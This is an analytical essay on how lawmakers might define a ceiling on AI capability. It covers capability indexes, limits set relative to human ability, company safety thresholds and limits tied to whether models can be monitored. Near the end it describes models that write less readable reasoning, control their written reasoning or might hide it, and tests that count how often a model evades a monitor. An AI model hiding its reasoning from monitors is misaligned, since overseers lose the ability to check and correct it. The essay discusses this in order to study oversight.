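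Models have since caught up. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the third version, ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar environments. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That is impressive evidence of fast learning, but the count covers only actions taken inside the test and leaves out the vast amount of earlier training, which Chollet's definition is supposed to take into account.

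### How a capability index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses only tests that people have run, so it doesn't have to account for all possible environments. It addresses the practical problem that models from different years are rarely evaluated on the same tests. An old model gets nothing right on a hard new mathematics benchmark, and a new model gets nearly everything right on an old benchmark, so neither benchmark measures how far apart the models are.

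*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method behind the index. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which says how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve on which a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%, and one a unit below scores 12%. The researchers collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and had a program find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through other models scored on both of their benchmarks. Epoch AI now uses more than fifty benchmarks, which *Frontier Lag* (2026) groups into coding, mathematics, agentic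 tasks, knowledge and writing.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark, while Epoch AI's published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the published index, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to Globaia, which charts the index.

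Ratios between scores on such a scale mean nothing. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the published scale but 46% higher on the original scale, where they scored 2.65 and 1.81. Comparing gaps between scores is safer, because a gap twice as large as another stays twice as large when Epoch AI moves the zero or changes the unit. But the comparison still depends on assuming one particular S-shaped curve.

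### An order without a unit

The researchers also converted capability (C) into the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Their fitted formula gives e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes.

| Model | Capability (original scale) | Task length from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
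| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours 1 minute |

The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o was slightly larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5 when measured in capability units, but about 22 times smaller when measured in minutes. The benchmark results can't show which unit gives the true size of the improvement.

A ceiling depends only on the order in which a scale ranks models. If C is a model's capability, L is the limit and h is any strictly increasing function, then C is at or below L exactly when h(C) is at or below h(L). A limit set at o3's level would therefore allow GPT-4o and forbid GPT-5 whether capability is measured by C or by h(C).

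Unlike a ceiling, a speed limit needs a unit of measurement. The capability of the best models had been rising by a steady 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to task length multiplying by 7.6 each year. Suppose a law barred any year's gain from exceeding the previous year's. The trend would comply if the regulator measured capability units, because the gain is the same each year, but not if the regulator measured task length in minutes, because that gain grows each year. In this respect, a ceiling is easier to define than the slower pace many people prefer.

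Legislators could even forbid any system that ranks above a named model, without setting a number. They would have to freeze the index, because Epoch AI recalculates everything as new models and benchmarks arrive, and Globaia notes that earlier scores can shift by a few points. Otherwise, a legal model just below the limit could become illegal because somebody had tested a different model.

### The general factor and what it leaves out

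A single score is useful only if abilities tend to rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common the general factor, or g.

AI models show a similar pattern. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the single capability number accounted for 81% of the variation between models on average. The number also predicted task length better than most individual benchmarks did. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, whose analysis the paper cites, found that two combinations of benchmark results were enough to explain most of the variation between models. One corresponded roughly to general ability. Burnham called the other "Claudiness" because it described a profile common in Claude models, with strong coding and weaker vision and mathematics.

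The index's errors show the same profile. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The index's developers conclude that a single number cannot fully describe what AI can do.

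Another reason to be careful with the 81% is that the sample runs from early, weak models to recent, strong ones, and nearly everything improved over that time. Abilities that all improve over time will look like one ability in such a sample. A regulator would mostly need to compare models of about the same age near the limit, where the general trend helps least. When the paper appeared, the ten best models were all within about 0.2 units of one another, whereas GPT-4 and GPT-5 were more than a unit apart.

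A general factor summarises the tests that went into it, for the kind of test-taker that took them. Chollet compares it with physical fitness. If researchers tested people on sprinting, swimming and throwing, the results would correlate, and the researchers could calculate a general factor of fitness. That factor would be real and useful, but it would not mean that a very fit person could cope with any physical task. Nobody can survive on the surface of Venus, for example. Human minds are specialised too. People navigate well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

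For that reason Chollet rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence, but he thinks it makes sense to aim for a well-defined threshold within a stated range of tasks. Someone who wants a ceiling could accept his view and set the ceiling for tasks that matter to people.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues made a list of this kind in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide it into ten domains taken from the psychology of human abilities. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 scored a little under 60%, with full marks in mathematics but zero for storing long-term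 memories.

The ten separate scores are more informative than the total, which could be the same for two very different systems. The equal weights are a reasonable way to express an interest in breadth, but nobody discovered them in the data. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. However good a system is at mathematics, it earns no more than 10% for it, so the total cannot express a limit above human level. (Setting a limit by comparison with people raises problems of its own.)

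### Two abilities and one limit

Suppose a regulator scores models out of ten on programming and persuasion. A specialist scores 9 on programming and 3 on persuasion, and an all-rounder scores 6 on both. If the regulator takes a weighted average of each model's scores and sets a limit between the two averages, the weights determine which model is illegal.

| Weight on programming | Specialist (9, 3) | All-rounder (6, 6) | Model above the limit |
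|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.2 | 6.0 | Specialist |
| 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 | Neither, since they tie |
| 30% | 4.8 | 6.0 | All-rounder |

Even if nobody sets an index's weights deliberately, the choice of benchmarks determines them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty in effect doubles its weight. If the regulator averages the test scores and sets the limit at 6.5, both models are legal with an average of 6. If somebody then divides the programming test into two halves and publishes them as separate tests, the specialist's scores become 9, 9 and 3. Its average rises to 7, which makes it illegal even though neither the model nor the questions have changed.

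The regulator could avoid having to weight abilities by capping each one separately. A limit of 7 on each would ban the specialist and allow the all-rounder. But it would also ban a harmless program that is very good at one thing, unless the law exempted it, and any ability missing from the list would have no limit. Miotti's 2025 definition is too narrow, because it requires a system to beat humans at every cognitive task. If the line were 7, it would cover neither model.

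Separate caps also don't account for how abilities combine. If an attack requires both programming and persuasion, multiplying the two scores might give a rough measure of the danger. The result is 27 for the banned specialist, 36 for the legal all-rounder and 49 for a model that scores exactly 7 on each. To keep every legal model at or below 27, the regulator would have to lower both limits to about 5.2, which would ban the all-rounder as well.

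A cap on the weighted sum counts every listed ability but lets developers trade one for another. If programming and persuasion each have a weight of one half and the limit is 6.5, a model may score 10 on programming as long as it scores no more than 3 on persuasion. A developer could therefore make a model worse at something harmless to gain room for something dangerous. Such trades look feasible, since O'Brien and colleagues removed knowledge of dangerous biology from their models without observing any loss of unrelated abilities. Developers could also split the work between two models, one scoring 9 on programming and 3 on persuasion and the other scoring the reverse. Both models would be under the limit, but a system that sends each task to the better one would score about 9 on both abilities.

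Using both repairs would work better than using either alone. A limit on the weighted sum would restrain general ability, and separate limits on a few abilities would prevent the worst trades between abilities. The regulator would still have to decide which abilities deserve their own limits, and no theory of intelligence can settle that because it depends on what people fear.

### Equal scores and unequal work

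Two of the strongest current models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tie on Epoch AI's index but differ in practical work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the standard on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to identify the key findings.

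A ceiling based on the index would treat these two models as equals, even though someone who wanted to limit AI's ability to do research would not. Epoch AI's tasks come from a single organisation, and another employer's tasks might have shown a smaller gap or the reverse order. This is another problem for a single ceiling, because the models' ranking could depend on whose work the regulator chooses to test.

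### When a test runs out

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). About fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which Latent Space described as "completely saturating" the test. OpenAI also said that the model's results on FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and a hacking test called ExploitBench had reached the limit of what those tests could measure.

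On the S-shaped curve, the same increase in capability that takes a score from 5% to 97.6% would next take it only to about 99.997%. Fourteen months of equally rapid progress would therefore add less than two and a half points, and a regulator who watched only this score might think that progress had stopped.

Saturation is less of a problem for a ceiling, however, because a test only has to show whether a model is above the limit, not how far above. If the law set the limit at 50% on Tier 4, a model that scored 97.6% would clearly have broken it. A saturated test is useless only when the limit is above the range where its scores can distinguish between models.

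The limit has to be close to what existing models can do, because nobody can tell how difficult a set of questions is on the common scale until some models answer some of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that it may overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A legislator who wanted to allow models somewhat better than today's and forbid much better ones would be drawing the line where the scale is least reliable. To calibrate the harder tests, somebody would first have to build the models that the limit might forbid.

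### Whether one factor is good enough for a rule

Supporters of a measured ceiling can fairly reply that laws often use imperfect measures. A limit on blood alcohol is useful even though some people drive better at the limit than others do sober. If one factor explains most of the differences between models, a limit on that factor will cover most of the models that worry people.

There is good evidence for this reply when the differences are large. No sensible choice of weights would rank GPT-4 above Fable 5.2. *Frontier Lag*, which measures how far the models in academic papers are behind the frontier, repeated its analysis with two other capability scales and found that the direction of two of its main results did not change. If an index could not reliably order models within 0.2 units of each other, a government could allow for the error by setting the limit 0.2 units lower, which is a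 little over four months of progress at 0.55 units a year.

The reply is weaker once developers have a reason to design models around the limit. The general factor was found in models built to be good at nearly everything, so their abilities rose together. Under a ceiling on the index, a company would profit from raising the abilities that customers pay for and neglecting the others on the list, or from improving abilities that the index does not measure. The measured abilities would then be less correlated, so one number would summarize them less well. A blood alcohol limit does not have this problem, because drivers cannot change their bodies so that alcohol impairs them without showing up in their blood.

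## What a limit set relative to people would mean

Legislators who distrust capability indexes could compare AI with people instead. A rule that AI may be only so much smarter than people would keep its meaning after old benchmarks become too easy, and voters would understand it more easily than an index score of 150. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want such a limit. Before an inspector could apply one, someone would have to decide which people to compare AI with, whether those people may use AI, and whether to count one copy of a model or all of them.

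### Altman and Brockman's proposal

Altman and Brockman believe that AI should give people as much power as possible and leave them in control of the future. In their essay for OpenAI, they use this belief to justify both continuing to build smarter AI, which they call imperative, and limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it, as Constantin reports, and they want every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment.

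The limits would change over time, and could loosen as confidence in safety, security and alignment methods increases and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They favour perplexity as the common measure and would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. They want shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which they say put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

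Their reason for a limit is that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). They apply this reasoning even to perfectly aligned AI. This is an unusually strong position, because most arguments for limiting AI would disappear if it did exactly what people intended. The remaining worry is that people could not check whether it did, or could not understand the choices they were approving.

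People can sometimes understand a system that is far more capable than they are. Manheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, points out that people can mostly follow the games of AlphaZero, DeepMind's superhuman chess program. He thinks superintelligence might also stay understandable, or might reach levels that nobody can understand. But a spectator who follows every move would still lose to AlphaZero, so understanding a system does not guarantee control over it. People can also control some things they don't understand, as doctors did when they used general anaesthetics safely for decades without knowing how they worked. Altman and Brockman's "may" is therefore about right, since a system beyond human understanding is harder to control but not certain to escape.

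Altman and Brockman have changed their minds about what to limit. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. They also argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might not work. According to Reece, Altman and Brockman now focus on how much smarter than people AI should get, while Amodei is more concerned with how fast it advances.

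If H(t) is human ability at time t and m(t) is the lead that AI may have over it, their rule is

C(t) ≤ H(t) + m(t)

where C(t) is again the capability of the best system. Either term on the right can rise. If m rises only when developers show that their safety methods have improved, the limit still counts as a fixed ceiling. A rise in H is different. If people become more capable because they have better AI, the limit goes up without anyone showing that anything is safer.

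Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called OpenAI's two principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, since a real duty to prove safeguards could delay a company for years. It is fair to the first for now, because that principle doesn't set a level that a company could exceed.

### Which people

The level depends heavily on the people in the comparison.

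| AI compared with | Where the limit would fall |
|---|---|
| The median adult | Below current models on a wide range of tasks |
| The best expert in each field | Below current models in a few fields and above them in many |
| A large organisation | Depends on how many copies run, and how fast |
| A person using AI | Rises as AI improves |

OpenAI's standard for superintelligence is easy to misreport, and coverage of its April 2026 policy paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", gave three different versions. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal*, described superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest humans. The Decoder gave OpenAI's definition as AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when AI assists them. *OpenAI Unveils New Deal Blueprint for Superintelligence* described it as AI that outperforms the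 collective brilliance of humanity. A system could beat every person working alone and still be far from matching eight billion people working together, so a court would reach different verdicts under these three wordings.

Even "the smartest humans" could mean the best person in each field or the most capable person overall. Suppose a system equals the best living expert in each of a hundred fields. A limit applied field by field would allow it, because it surpasses no one in any of them, but a limit that compared it with whole people would forbid it, since no single person has ever been the best at a hundred things. The second reading fits Altman and Brockman's worry better, because such a system could combine ideas from law, virology and computer security in ways that no human expert could follow alone.

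A ban on AI doing anything that no person can do would come too late. In November, Anthropic's unreleased model settled the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Landymore calls the solution AI-written and says it seems to show that AI can make scientific discoveries on its own. Pocket calculators and chess programs also outperform every person at their tasks, so the rule would need an exemption for narrow tools. That exemption would not cover a general model that proves famous theorems, and legislators would have to decide how many such feats a legal model may perform.

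AI is still well below people on a measure of learning efficiency like Chollet's. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher who works on reducing the data needed for pretraining writes that language models lag very far behind humans by that standard. A limit at the human level of learning efficiency would therefore allow every current model and a great deal of further progress in mathematics, hacking and persuasion. The researcher is not reassured by the gap and thinks the models' ability to steer the world may keep rising quickly anyway.

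Allowing AI a certain lead over people raises a further problem, because someone has to specify the lead's size. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that intelligence tests don't measure amounts. A modern IQ score gives a person's distance from the average of a reference group. Like a capability index, it provides a ranking but no unit of intelligence, so someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70.

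An IQ scale is also limited by the number of people it can compare. Scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If they followed the bell curve exactly, the highest scorer among eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average, at roughly 195. There would be nobody above that score to compare with, so an IQ of 300 would have no clear meaning.

Brock's objection does not defeat a limit set exactly at the human level, which only requires ranking AI systems as above or below people. It does count against a limit set somewhat above people, which Altman and Brockman appear to want, because that requires a unit to measure how far above. In some fields, a contest can supply the unit. Under the chess rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten of every eleven points available in their games, whether the players are people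 or programs. Nobody has a comparable contest for intelligence in general.

### When the people use AI

OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* lists increasing people's capabilities among the company's aims. Altman and Brockman would let the limits on AI rise as human capabilities grow, and they don't exclude growth that comes from using AI. If such growth counts, advances in AI that make people more capable also raise the limits on AI.

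Suppose that people without AI score 100 on some agreed scale, and the law lets AI score 10 points more than people. The first legal model may score 110. If users gain half of that 10-point advantage, they score 105 and the limit rises to 115. Users then gain half of a 15-point advantage, so they score 107.5 and the limit rises to 117.5. Each rise is half the last, and the limit never passes 120. In general, if users gain a share k of the AI's advantage over unaided people, and the permitted lead is m, the limit approaches 100 + m/(1 − k).

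| Share of the advantage that users gain | First limit | Fourth limit | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Half | 110 | 118.8 | 120 |
| Nine-tenths | 110 | 134.4 | 200 |
| All | 110 | 140 | None |

The circularity therefore defeats the limit only when people gain everything AI can do. On many tasks they easily can, because a person who copies out a model's answer performs exactly as well as the model. If everyone has the best model, AI can outperform its users only when they make the result worse, by overruling correct answers or taking too long. Under OpenAI's definition, as The Decoder reports it, superintelligence would then begin roughly when people have nothing left to add, which is very late to start limiting AI.

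Whether the Riemann proof exceeds human ability depends on the reference chosen. Anthropic's model has gone beyond human ability if the reference is a mathematician working alone, but if the mathematician has the best available AI, the proof is an example of human ability and raises the limit.

Legislators could break the loop by comparing AI only with unaided people. But unaided ability grows slowly, so Altman and Brockman's provision for growing human capabilities would then have almost no effect. In many countries average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, and psychologists still argue over how much of that was a real gain in intelligence. Legislators could instead compare AI with people who use models available on a fixed date, such as the end of 2026. People would still improve with practice, but new models would not raise the standard.

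Altman and Brockman want a limit because they worry about losing understanding and control, so the best repair is to measure human ability by what people can check rather than what they can produce. Someone who copies out a model's proof without following it has the proof but no control over the model. On this measure, k is probably well below one. It could rise if models became better at explaining their work, but people would then have to know that the explanations were honest.

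### Speed, copies and quality

A system can outperform people without being cleverer than they are. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

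Suppose a model is exactly as able as a good human engineer, and its owner runs 10,000 copies at 20 times human speed. If the copies keep human hours, they do 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 person-years of work in one year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, but a computer can run for all 8,760, which raises the total to about 876,000 person-years. None of this would change the model's score on any test of ability.

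Copies and speed help with different kinds of work. Suppose a project needs 1,000 person-years, 100 of which must be done in sequence because each step depends on the last. If the rest can be divided perfectly, the project takes these times.

| Workers | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| One person | 1,000 years |
| One copy at 20 times human speed | 50 years |
| 10,000 people | About 100 years |
| 10,000 copies at 20 times human speed | About 5 years |

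Adding more copies to the last row would save less than two days, because the steps that must happen in order take up nearly all of the five years. Real projects would gain less than this. Engineers have to wait for experiments and deliveries, and copies of one model miss the same things, so 10,000 of them would get less done than 10,000 different people. If the project needs an idea that no good engineer could have, only a smarter model would help.

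Altman and Brockman write of "how smart" superintelligence becomes, which most naturally means quality. A limit on quality alone would permit all 200,000 person-years of work a year. Nobody could follow that much work either, even if each piece was easy to understand. If a human reviewer can check ten person-years of work in a year, the owner would need 20,000 reviewers. Bostrom also argued that any one form of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Two hundred thousand engineers' worth of AI research each year seems a plausible way to find a design for a smarter model, even though the ceiling would prohibit training it.

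A regulator could limit quantity directly by capping the number of copies multiplied by their speed. Efficiency gains would weaken this cap less than they would weaken a cap on inference hardware. If a developer halves the computation each copy needs, chips that ran 10,000 copies can run 20,000 at the same speed. A hardware cap would allow the increase, while a cap set at 10,000 copies at that speed would still prevent it. However, inspectors would have to count copies inside every large data centre, whereas a chip cap requires them only to count chips.

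### The model, the system or the deployment

The rule also has to specify what must stay below the limit. It could be the model, meaning the weights alone, which an inspector can test once before release. It could be a system, meaning a model plus its tools, memory, instructions and inference compute. Or it could be a deployment, meaning every copy an organisation runs.

Testing the model alone is simplest but can badly understate what people will do with it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving any problem in a difficult set. Its owner adds a program that recognises correct solutions and lets the model try each problem 20 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A 50% limit would allow the model but prohibit this system, although both use the same weights.

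Inspectors could test each model with the best tools and a large inference budget. This is much better than testing the weights alone, but customers will build new tools after the inspection. If an open-weight model becomes illegal a year after its release, nobody can take it back. A government could make customers responsible for the systems they build, but it would then have to supervise thousands of companies instead of a handful of developers.

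In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever of OpenAI compared whole deployments of AI with human organizations. They thought it conceivable that, within ten years, AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The 10,000 copies in the example above do the work of a company with 200,000 employees, so they could match a large corporation's output without any copy exceeding an expert. A translation service, however, may do more work than all the world's human translators without threatening anyone's control of anything. An owner could also evade a limit on deployments by dividing the copies among several companies.

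A workable rule would probably need to limit the quality of any system, tested with good tools, and also the size of a deployment, but only for systems that do certain kinds of work, such as AI research or hacking. This would cover more of what people fear than a single limit does, but it would be far from Altman and Brockman's simple idea of how smart AI is relative to people.

### The argument from small steps

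Even if legislators settled all of this and chose a level, a critic could object that no level can be right, because ability rises gradually and nothing special happens at any one point. This objection has the form of an ancient puzzle called the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems no amount of sand is a heap. Applied to AI, the argument goes as follows.

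1. A system at level 0 is safe.
2. For every level n, if a system at level n is safe, then a system at level n + 1, which is only very slightly more capable, is also safe.
3. Therefore a system at level 1,000 is safe, and so is one at any higher level.

The reasoning is valid, so rejecting the conclusion means rejecting a premise. The second premise looks hard to deny, because denying it seems to imply an exact level at which a safe system becomes dangerous. Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, accept this consequence for vague words generally. They think that sharp boundaries exist but nobody can know where they are.

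A regulator can answer this argument more easily by treating safety as a matter of degree. Suppose each step adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance that people lose control. Nobody would notice one step, but 1,000 of them add 50 points. The second premise is then slightly false at every step, and the small errors add up to a large one. The argument also works in reverse. If a system at level 1,000 is dangerous, and taking away a tiny amount of ability never makes a dangerous system safe, then a pocket calculator is dangerous. Since the same reasoning supports both conclusions, it can't be a good reason to reject a limit.

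It still describes well how a limit might fail. A developer can truthfully tell a regulator that its new model is only 2% more capable than the last legal one. If the regulator accepts that reasoning 35 times, the limit doubles. Limits that are meant to change over time are especially vulnerable to this reasoning. Altman and Brockman's second principle protects against it, provided that regulators demand evidence of better safeguards for every increase, however small.

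Legislators often set exact limits on things that vary gradually. People don't suddenly become wise enough to vote when they turn 18, and driving at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50. The limits work because people know what they are, officials can check them, and everyone gets the same treatment. A voting age of 17 or 19 would work almost as well. A ceiling on AI likewise doesn't have to match a natural boundary, as long as it falls somewhere in the region where the danger becomes serious.

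The comparison with speed limits weakens because governments can learn from mistakes on the roads. Millions of drivers break speed limits, most without doing harm, and officials can study the crashes and lower the limit on a dangerous stretch. If a single AI system above the true danger level could take control permanently, nobody could adjust the limit afterwards. Suppose experts think this level is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 on some scale. A limit of 150 would have a 50% chance of being too high. To reduce that chance to 1%, the government would have to set the limit at 101, which would forbid many systems that would probably have been safe.

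Governments sometimes set limits where one breach could be catastrophic. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which OpenAI's leaders took as a model in 2023, treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed to make a bomb. Critics have long argued that a skilled designer needs much less. The number has still been useful, because inspectors can weigh plutonium and every bomb requires some minimum quantity of it. Legislators who want a ceiling on AI would be using a much vaguer measure.

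The possibility of an irreversible breach is therefore a reason to set the limit low, but it doesn't support having no limit. A limit that turns out to be too low is usually easier to correct, since the government can raise it later. But if a stronger model would have helped doctors cure a disease a few years earlier, raising the limit later doesn't help the patients who died in the meantime.

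## Limits set by tested abilities or by whether a model can be monitored

A government that cannot define a general level of intelligence could limit something more specific. It could name dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and forbid any model that has them. Or it could allow development only while people can still monitor what models do. But inspectors can fully check a model against either rule only after it exists, and by then the developer may have broken the limit.

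### Thresholds in the companies' safety policies

The leading developers already test for specific abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes policies in which companies specify in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One such ability is helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for it, evaluators can have novices simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

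Such tests can be imprecise. Suppose 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it. The model seems to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the true increase could be from about 5 to 35 points.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model rates "High" for hacking if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automatically finding and exploiting important software flaws. In April 2025, OpenAI judged that its models o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any category. By March 2026, it was treating a general-purpose model as High for hacking for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI added safeguards and released the model.

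Under the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI would halt development of a model rated Critical, the top rating, until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has still released new models since its August announcement about Critical hacking ability.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its policy, a model reaches one of them if people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. The company must then tighten security and make a documented case that the risk is acceptable before releasing the model.

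Anthropic has a similar threshold, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes as AI-assisted research "doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve". In November 2026 it was hard to tell whether Anthropic had crossed it.

| Date | Source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| November 5 | METR, reviewing Anthropic's risk report | Models from July 15 had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold already |
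| November 9 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic's amended prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by the models it expects to build |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. Zinner points out that Anthropic's two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading. METR's estimate of the speed-up is centred exactly on the threshold, but its range is too wide to show whether the threshold has been reached. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported only the central figure.

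Anthropic kept working after the threshold was met. 机器之心 reports that the company is using its strongest unreleased model internally, and is using the delay to its next model's pretraining to work on alignment and on protecting the weights from theft.

### From a threshold to a ceiling

A legislature could turn these thresholds into fixed ceilings, but it would have to remove the exception for adequate safeguards and take control of the wording, which companies now revise themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such revisions may well make a threshold more accurate, but the threshold isn't fixed as long as the company can change it.

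The legislature would also have to decide which abilities to list. An early defence of such policies, *RSPs are pauses done right*, argued that the choice hardly matters, because most dangerous abilities should rise together and measuring any of them should be enough. As with a capability index, this would no longer hold once developers had a reason to design models around the limit. A developer could filter biology out of the training data so that a model tested below the limit on pathogens but was still excellent at hacking.

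Companies are also running out of tests that models fail. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies defend their releases partly by putting an upper bound on the risk. If a model can't answer textbook questions about viruses, it probably can't design one. Once it answers them all, the test can't show whether it could design one. The post suggests testing models on problems nobody has solved. These would be harder, but nobody knows in advance how hard an unsolved problem is, so it would be difficult to base a legal limit on them.

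### As far as people can monitor

The limits that Altman, Brockman and Pachocki propose all depend on how well people can monitor models. Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

Much monitoring today relies on the reasoning a model writes down before it answers or acts. People could not keep up with reading it all, so another model usually reads it and alerts them to anything suspicious. This monitoring may work less well as models improve. OpenAI has found that models with lower pretraining loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its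 written reasoning when asked to. According to 机器之心, Kaplan concedes all of this but replies that better pretraining also produces better monitors.

If M(t) is the capability of the strongest model that people can adequately monitor at time t, the rule is

C(t) ≤ M(t)

M is not fixed. If monitoring always improves faster than capability, the rule never blocks development and no level is permanently out of reach. If capability improves faster, it eventually reaches M, and development has to wait until monitoring improves. M could even fall, for example if researchers discovered that models had been hiding their reasoning all along. A legal model could then become illegal without having changed.

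M also depends on how a developer builds the model. Two equally capable systems could fall on opposite sides of the limit if one writes out its reasoning in plain English and the other reasons in numbers that nobody can read. So the rule doesn't strictly limit intelligence, but it has the advantage of rewarding developers for building systems that people can read.

The rule can still act as a ceiling while it is in force, because a company that cannot demonstrate adequate monitoring has to stop, however cheap chips become. Whether the ceiling stays fixed over the long run depends on what people accept as a monitor. Suppose a trusted model can monitor another that scores up to five points higher on some index, and each model that passes becomes the next monitor. The limit can then rise five points every round without end, and better chips and algorithms help to raise it. Mistakes would also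 build up. If each round has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that ten rounds are all sound is only about 60%. A limit that required people to follow the model's reasoning themselves would rise much more slowly, so it would be closer to a fixed ceiling.

Somebody would also have to define adequate monitoring. Evaluators can instruct a model to try to do something forbidden without alerting the monitor, and count how often it succeeds. If the monitor catches all of 300 attempts, evaluators can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of similar attempts. To be as confident that it misses fewer than one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 attempts without a miss. If a company's agents did a million tasks a day and one task in a thousand involved an attempt, a monitor that missed 1% would let through ten a day.

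### Kaplan's set of measures

According to 机器之心, Kaplan proposes using several measures instead of making one number the limit. Developers would still use pretraining loss as an early warning, but would also track the finished model's score on a capability index, whether it can escape monitoring in tests, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved.

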